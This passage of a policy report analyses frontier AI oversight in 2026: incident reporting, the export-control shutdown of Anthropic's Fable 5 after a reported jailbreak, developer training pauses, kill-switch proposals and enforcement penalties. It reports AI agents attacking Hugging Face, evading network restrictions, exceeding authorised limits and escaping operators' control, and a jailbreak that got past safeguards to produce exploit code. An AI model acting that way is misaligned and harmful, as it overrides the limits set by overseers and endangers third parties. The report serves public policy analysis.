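The Federal Trade Commission is also relying on general consumer protection law. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. When it confirmed the investigation, the commission did not say whether it had found any violation. Consumer law suits cases where a company misled its customers, but it fits poorly when the victim is not a customer, such as a government website.

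The White House has moved towards mandatory incident reporting but has not yet created a legal duty. Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, pointed to 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through a State Department website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says his group is considering mandatory reports and has 120 days from 4 October, or until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. The group has since called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it did not say how compliance would be monitored or name a sanction. No statute backs the group's statement, so it is closer to strong pressure than to law. In Congress, Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would reportedly also expand incident reporting.

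Australia has gone furthest in turning an incident into a plan for legislation. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it also promised a regulator that could penalise frontier companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". The review also recommended considering time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and support for reporting near misses, which would fill the largest gap in California's definition. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.

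The Australian government has not yet published a draft law, a deadline or a definition of the companies it would cover. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the announcement also sets no limits on how officials may use the information in a report. A developer that expects its report to be used as evidence against it will have its lawyers write as little as possible, but complete immunity would let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting quickly. Australia could protect prompt reports of near misses while leaving companies liable for serious harm and for hiding what they know.

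## Stopping or withdrawing a model

The European Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have written powers to take a model or service off the market. The US government has no such power designed for AI, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline about a day after Amazon complained about one of them.

| | Halt training | Delay a release | Withdraw a released model |
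|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No clear power | Not routinely, because models need no approval | Yes, under Article 93 of the AI Act |
| CAC | No clear power | Yes, by withholding a public service's filing | Yes, by suspending the service or having app stores remove it |
| US Commerce Department | No clear power | Through an export licence or informal pressure | Through an export licence, on disputed legal grounds |
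| British government | No AI-specific power | No AI-specific power | No AI-specific power |
| The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has published the parameters |

### Written powers in the EU and China

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and can fine a developer that ignores the request. Under the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while recall also takes it away from those who already have it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both by cutting off access.

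The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this in an emergency. Its AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their incidents came at a much earlier stage of the process.

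In China, the CAC can stop a public service from launching by not accepting its filing. After launch, the 2023 Interim Measures let officials order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Officials can also have a foreign service blocked. The CAC used its removal powers on a large scale in the 2026 Qinglang campaign, but mainly against unregistered services and banned content.

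American states have less power over releases. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban when it amended the RAISE Act. California's attorney general can ask a judge for an injunction under older laws, including the ones he used to sue OpenAI in November. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Both remedies require a legal violation and usually take months.

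### Fable 5 goes offline

The Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic:

1. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.
2. On 10 June, a well-known jailbreaker claims on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.
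3. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning.
4. On 12 June, officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they give it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
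5. At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m., users have lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick required an individual licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes him as saying that the requirement would apply "until further notice". It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff, unless they were permanent residents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that it could also affect American companies whose internal software sent foreign employees' requests to the models.

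Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Americans to lose access too. That is plausible because a few hours earlier officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to take both models down altogether.

### What the two sides said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would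 "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave a different account, saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

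Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. This is fairly good evidence that the bypass was minor, though Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside expert. It doesn't rule out that officials knew of something worse.

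The two sides also disagree about whether the government had approved the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". Executive Order 14409 has no approval procedure, so a company has no official document to cite if officials later change their minds.

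Officials also gave several reasons for the shutdown, each calling for a different remedy. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed, which was up to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic could do little to speed that up. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter raised the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere using the models. The obvious remedy for that is checking customers. Unless a company knows which of these concerns matters most, it can't tell what it has to do to get the shutdown lifted.

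### The terms of restoration

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations and government agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

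These duties resemble those in a safety statute, but they apply to one company and came out of a private negotiation. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably safe, so that a minor bypass would usually reach only low-risk material.

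Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others then began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposal scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how much more an attacker can do than with existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain it.

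A scale like this might have clarified the argument in June, but it probably wouldn't have settled it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, but it might score high on the last two because it consisted of a fairly simple request. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the scores and which scores would justify taking a model off the market.

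### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The Commerce Department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

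The main legal problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send a prompt to a server and get an answer back, while the parameters stay on the server. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

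The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, or that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds some of this plausible. But the second argument supports blocking dangerous answers more than cutting off a foreign customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Lutnick's order also went beyond the rule he cited, covering nearly every foreigner in the world when the rule concerns only military-intelligence users tied to a list of countries that includes China and Russia. He also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology, a power it had apparently never used before.

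Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that under the major questions doctrine Congress must speak clearly before an agency can claim such a large power. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may find nothing left to decide. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. The department could therefore use the same theory again before any judge has ruled on it.

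### The case for emergency discretion

An official who hears that a jailbreak has unlocked a dangerous ability can't be sure how bad it is. If a shutdown proves mistaken, customers lose some days of access, while waiting could let foreign attackers get what they need, which can't be undone. It therefore makes sense to stop access first and examine the technical evidence later, as Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues. Officials may also have secret evidence they can't share with the company. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

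This is a good argument for a short suspension, and a rigid procedure could do harm in an emergency. Under the EU's ordinary timetable, a developer that received a proposed order on 11 June would have had until 25 June to respond. But the argument gets weaker as officials get more time to check the facts. It also depends on the shutdown removing a danger. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same help from several models that stayed online.

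Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a statutory agency that could still act quickly, but within limits. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim, could then impose a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed the deadline. A narrow jailbreak would normally lead to a fix and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

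If the agency had received Amazon's report on the evening of 11 June, it would have finished its first check on 14 June. Fable 5 would have stayed online over the weekend, a serious mistake if Sacks was right but a sensible decision if Anthropic was. The agency might not have issued its full finding until mid-July, two weeks after the actual shutdown ended. The proposal's main advantages are therefore an independent check and a milder remedy rather than a faster answer.

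Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also sees a role for Congress. By early December, Congress had not passed a law creating such a process.

### The effect on testers

Voluntary testing works best when companies talk openly about their models' weaknesses. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. A company that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that officials might respond by shutting the model down. It may also become more careful about which outside researchers it gives access to, since a partner's report led to the shutdown in June.

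The record since June doesn't settle whether fear of the government makes companies' cooperation less honest. Anthropic offered the government more access, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and later submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Fear may increase this kind of formal cooperation, but a company can hand over a model on time and still avoid writing down its worst doubts about it. Outsiders would find that change very hard to measure.

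A fixed procedure would reduce this problem if it treated prompt reporting as a reason for leniency. Developers would still have something to fear, as they should if their model is dangerous, but they could estimate the consequences before reporting.

### Pauses that developers chose

Developers made most of the publicly known decisions to stop training in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Because a training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, the company could stop the riskiest work and continue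 with the rest.

In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much broader pause. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered all other training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and their use with tools such as web browsers. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

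Developers can pause training without losing the work already done, because they regularly save copies of the model and can restart from the latest one. The main drawback is delay, especially when competitors keep going. OpenAI accepted such delays several times, which suggests that it took the problem seriously. It also had commercial reasons to stop, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions, and further attacks would have brought more lawsuits.

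Even so, OpenAI decided when to stop, what the pause would cover and what would count as safe enough to restart, without needing a regulator's agreement. Staff may also keep using a model after a company shelves its public release, although OpenAI's September pause also restricted internal use.

Anthropic made a more general promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported.

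The case for the change is reasonable. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up with more dangerous models. A promise that a company expects to break is also worth little. But the new condition removes the promise when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

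Anthropic paused part of its training in August, after it had dropped the pledge, so a company can still stop without one. But this partial pause doesn't show what the company would do if safety required it to stop developing its best model for a year. A binding rule for all developers would remove much of the competitive reason to refuse, at least for companies the rule could apply to. This may be why Anthropic could drop its own pledge in February and then, in June, ask for the government to have the power to block releases.

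### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in less than five hours because every request went through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run and copy it without contacting the developer.

*The Wrong Lever*, by adakonig, argues that an off-switch works only on a model with an owner who can be ordered to use it. The Commission could use Article 93 to stop a developer from offering an open-weight model in the EU, but the developer cannot disable copies that other people hold. A regulator can also order a website to remove the model's files, which makes them harder to find. American export rules are even less suited to withdrawing such a model, because they generally exempt software that its owner has published.

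The Fable 5 shutdown may have made open-weight models more attractive. Lawfare reports that the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use them so that they could "control their fate". For a hospital that depends on a model, this is a sensible precaution against a sudden order from Washington, but it also means that a later order, even a justified one, would affect fewer users. This makes the decision to publish a model's parameters the most important one, and only China's filing process comes close to requiring official approval for it. That process applies to public services, so a developer could avoid it by publishing the parameters without launching a chatbot.

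### Stopping a model before release

Most powers to stop a model apply only when a company sells it, offers it as a public service or exports it. A company that trains a model and uses it only in-house may do none of these things. Lutnick's order was an unusual exception because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. It still let American staff use them and did not stop the company from training a successor.

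California came close to adopting a broader rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, including during training. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, because legislators accepted that nobody could shut down the others. The developer would normally have decided when to shut a model down.

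The AI Kill Switch Act, co-introduced by Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, takes up the same idea. Its supporters worry that an AI system could resist its operators, a danger that an ordinary order to a company doesn't address. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the bill. A reliable switch would be useful if a model escaped its developer's control. Developers can already shut down a model that still obeys them, but the law has to settle who can order a shutdown and what evidence they need.

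An order to halt training raises a further difficulty, because officials would have to predict what the finished system could do. They might have only early test results, the amount of compute and the previous model's record to go on. Requiring developers to test at set points during training would help, since officials could then stop a run at the next test instead of guessing at the start.

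## Penalties and the capacity to enforce them

California can seek at most $1 million from a frontier developer for each violation of SB 53. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which could soon exceed $2 billion for the largest AI companies. By early December 2026, neither had announced a penalty against a frontier developer under its AI law.

### The maximum fines

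| Law | Maximum penalty | Who decides | Main breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Missing or deficient documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, failure to follow the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Much the same as California's |
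| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission; the developer can appeal to the EU's courts | Breaches of the duties for general-purpose models, misleading answers to officials, refusing access to a model, ignoring an order to reduce a risk |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | The CAC and other authorities | Leaving banned content online or neglecting network security, with especially serious consequences |

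National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that New York can also charge $1,000 a day for certain filing failures and false information.

The penalty clause in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, covers only large frontier developers. A start-up that spends billions on a frontier model but sells nothing must report serious incidents, but faces no penalty under the clause for failing to do so. New York's $1 million and $3 million penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. In the EU, however, the Commission can fine a developer €15 million even if it has no turnover.

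SB 53 also leaves open what counts as one violation. If a company ignores its own framework for 30 days, the state could argue for 30 violations and the company for one. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would settle this by fining companies for each day of a violation. Under the bill, a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would now include the start-up.

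Illinois can't penalise anyone for breaching SB 315's framework and audit duties until they begin in 2028.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI set no fines of their own and refer officials to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines, up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, but only for mishandling personal data. A developer that handles personal data properly would not face a fine of that size, even if its model were dangerous. The Cyberspace Administration of China has shown that it will use such powers, fining the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2022 for breaking data and cybersecurity laws.

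### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money gains from a breach when

G > p × F

G is what the company gains from the breach, F is the size of the penalty, and p is the probability that the company will have to pay it. For a company to pay, someone has to notice the breach, the regulator has to take up the case, and the case has to succeed. If a regulator notices 40% of breaches, acts on half of those and wins three-quarters of its cases, p is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 15%.

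In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, an unaudited figure. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of that year's revenue.

The second comparison overstates the EU's power to penalize, because Article 101 uses turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's turnover was $15 billion last year and it now earns $70 billion a year, the Commission can fine it at most $450 million, a little over two days of current revenue. In EU competition law, the preceding year means the year before the decision. If judges read Article 101 the same way, a slow investigation would raise the maximum fine for a company still growing.

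Suppose a developer's framework requires a month of extra security work before it releases a model, and skipping the work would bring in $50 million of extra profit:

| Penalty | Size | Probability needed to make the breach unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | No probability is high enough |
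| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), repeat violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | Above 56% |
| EU maximum, turnover of $15 billion | $450 million | Above 11% |
| EU maximum, turnover of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | Above 2.4% |

The company could pay the fine for one violation in both states and still make a substantial profit from it. The EU's maximum fines are much higher, but regulators rarely impose them. Under Article 101 the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum on the company with $15 billion in turnover, the fine would be $45 million, and the company would profit from the breach even if it were certain to get caught.

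This calculation leaves out a lot. One breach often leads to others, since a company that skips required safeguards may also mislead the public about them, and each counts separately. Customers may leave, governments may cancel contracts and victims may sue. A fuller condition is

G > (p × F) + (q × L)

where q is the probability that the breach becomes public and L is everything else it then costs the company. If q is 10% and L is $600 million, the second term is $60 million, which is enough to deter the breach with no fine at all.

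L is hard to estimate. OpenAI's reported revenue was near $70 billion two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, so the attack had not driven away many customers. Every leading developer has had similar problems, so unhappy customers have few alternatives.

Private lawsuits add some risk. In November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking a court order rather than money (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which could be difficult for groups whose main concern is danger to the public. The RAISE Act does not let private parties sue over breaches of it.

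An order from a court or regulator to stop selling can hurt a company far more than most fines. A company with $70 billion in annual sales would lose about $1.3 billion for each week it couldn't sell. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year of EU enforcement, and he thinks the orders could harm companies more.

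### Who has the staff and the skill

The probability of a penalty depends largely on whether a regulator has people who can find a breach and prove it.

| Body | Money and staff | Technical skill | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Growing, with help from contractors and scientific advisers | Can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine |
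| CAISI | About $10 million a year | Experienced in testing unreleased models | None over developers |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | The longest public record of testing | None over developers |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | A new AI programme in the Attorney General's office | Still building it | Subpoenas and lawsuits; the emergency office reviews incident reports |
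| New York's Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | A new office and a new enforcement unit | Untested on frontier models | Can make rules; the Attorney General can sue |
| CAC | National, provincial and local offices | Strong on content, weaker on dangerous capabilities | Can refuse filings, suspend services and fine |

The EU has a law to enforce, which Britain lacks, but it has fewer people with experience of testing frontier models than Britain does. The AI Office's staff figure includes people who fund research and help European companies adopt AI, so the number supervising frontier models is much smaller. In 2025 the Commission offered contractors about €9 million to help it evaluate models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Hiring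 will remain difficult because researchers who can find hidden abilities in frontier models can usually earn several times a government salary at the companies that build them.

Since August, the AI Office has also accepted anonymous reports from employees and contractors of AI companies through a secure inbox. A company that builds on another developer's model can file a complaint about that developer. Citizens have a separate complaints tool, but Help Net Security notes that it does not cover the duties for general-purpose models. The office therefore depends mainly on insiders and business customers for tips about frontier developers, and customers are unlikely to know what happens before a release.

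California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report of the same interview, says the programme is meant to build expertise inside his office. His complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers, who can handle a case about misleading statements but would need outside experts to contest OpenAI's account of why its agents escaped.

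New York's financial department has more practice at supervising companies. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, it recently collected $19 million, an average of about $2.4 million each, from eight car insurers whose weak security had exposed customers' data. The department's cybersecurity rules have a 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in the RAISE Act, so its staff know how to check whether a company reported on time. But showing that a developer underestimated the risk of its model helping to make a biological weapon is much harder than showing that an insurer skipped a required security test.

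### The record to December 2026

The Commission has so far used Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, besides the questions about safety and security, it sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal compliance talks. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. He describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative.

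A request for information is an early step, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer, even if it never proves that the company broke any safety rule. A company that has kept poor records must therefore either admit this or risk a large fine.

Bonta has had more trouble getting answers. OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* filed by the California Attorney General's Office. The office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking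 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80-plus incidents are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

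Bonta did not ask for SB 53's penalties, even though he alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public, which seems very similar to conduct SB 53 prohibits. One likely reason is that the older laws he sued under let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

One of those laws, the Unfair Competition Law, allows penalties of just $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue at the reported rate. But the total depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the $2,500 figure. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, after the trial judge counted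 misleading marketing materials individually. Bonta could similarly argue that OpenAI committed a violation each time it gave a customer a false assurance about safety.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when Bonta filed his case, but their suits were about harm its chatbot allegedly did to users. Those suits could cost the company a lot of money without addressing whether it controls its most capable models.

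In China, the CAC's 2026 campaign removed thousands of AI products, but its published results mostly gave totals and cited large developers as examples of improvement. The companies named in sanctions have tended to be small firms punished over content. In 2024, for example, a district office in Chongqing warned Chuchang Technology, which ran an AI writing website, and suspended the site's text generator for 15 days over banned content. The penalty was quick and probably hurt a small company, but it did not concern dangerous capabilities.

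### What an absence of fines can mean

An absence of fines could mean that companies are complying, that the law is too new to have produced a case, or that the regulator is weak.

The EU has not yet issued a fine under its AI law, and the law's newness explains much of this. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. France's privacy regulator was much faster under the EU's data protection law, fining Google €50 million within eight months of the law taking effect. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months by early December, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence about either the office or the companies. If the office has announced no preliminary findings by late 2028, the law's newness will be a much weaker explanation.

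A regulator may be weak if companies miss its deadlines without consequence, if it learns of serious breaches from newspapers, or if it closes cases without explaining why. Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. For example, Virkkunen complained that the AI Office learned of some incidents from the press, which could reflect poor monitoring by the office or poor reporting by companies.

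A regulator may also have the power to act but be afraid to use it. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. California has a financial reason to hesitate. It attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is fairly good evidence that his office is willing to confront a large developer.

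A company may also avoid a fine because the law did not require it to act. According to California, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so the lack of a fine for failing to report it is not evidence of good conduct or weak enforcement.

Evidence of compliance has to come from someone who looked for breaches. An inspector could pick 60 promises at random from developers' safety frameworks and check each one against the company's records. If the companies had kept all 60, the inspector could be 95% confident that they were breaking fewer than 5% of their promises. This would work only if the inspector saw the full records and the promises were specific enough to check. The Illinois audits may supply some of this evidence from 2028, though the developers will choose the auditors.

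To show sooner whether a lack of fines reflects compliance, regulators could publish how many tips they received, how many investigations they opened and why they closed each one. If an office opened 20 investigations and found no breach in 18, its lack of fines would be reassuring. An office that had opened none would have no basis for saying that companies were complying.

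## How one country's rules affect oversight in others

Strict national AI rules can have two opposite effects, depending on the kind of rule. Developers may train or release their models elsewhere, out of the regulator's reach. If the country is a large market, its rules may instead raise standards everywhere, because companies would rather follow one set of rules than several.

### A race with one regulated team

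In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI succeeds. If it fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

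How much safety a team gives up depends on its enmity, e, towards its rivals. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds.

Suppose e is 1, and two teams with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 know each other's capability. The weaker team will cut its safety to zero if it must, because it prefers any chance of success to losing, so its best score is 0.5. The stronger team can beat that with safety just under 0.2, so it wins but has about an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

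In general, the stronger team's safety is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is the gap between the two capabilities and s cannot exceed 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, the stronger team could raise its safety to 0.4 and still win. The weaker team could overtake it only with safety below 0.2, and it would rather let a fairly safe rival succeed.

The paper has no regulator, but it is easy to add one that sets a minimum for s. The table keeps e at 1.

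| Minimum safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stronger team | Just under 0.2 | About 80% |
| 0.3, on the stronger team only | Weaker team | Just under 0.1 | About 90% |
| 0.6, on the stronger team only | Weaker team | Just under 0.4 | About 60% |
| 0.6, on both teams | Stronger team | Just under 0.8 | About 20% |

If the law requires a safety level of at least 0.6 from only the stronger team, that team can score at most 0.1, and the weaker team can beat it with any safety level below 0.4. If the same minimum binds both teams, the weaker team can't score more than −0.1, and the stronger team wins with more safety than the law requires. Applying the minimum to the weaker team alone would have the same result, so a leader benefits when someone regulates its rival.

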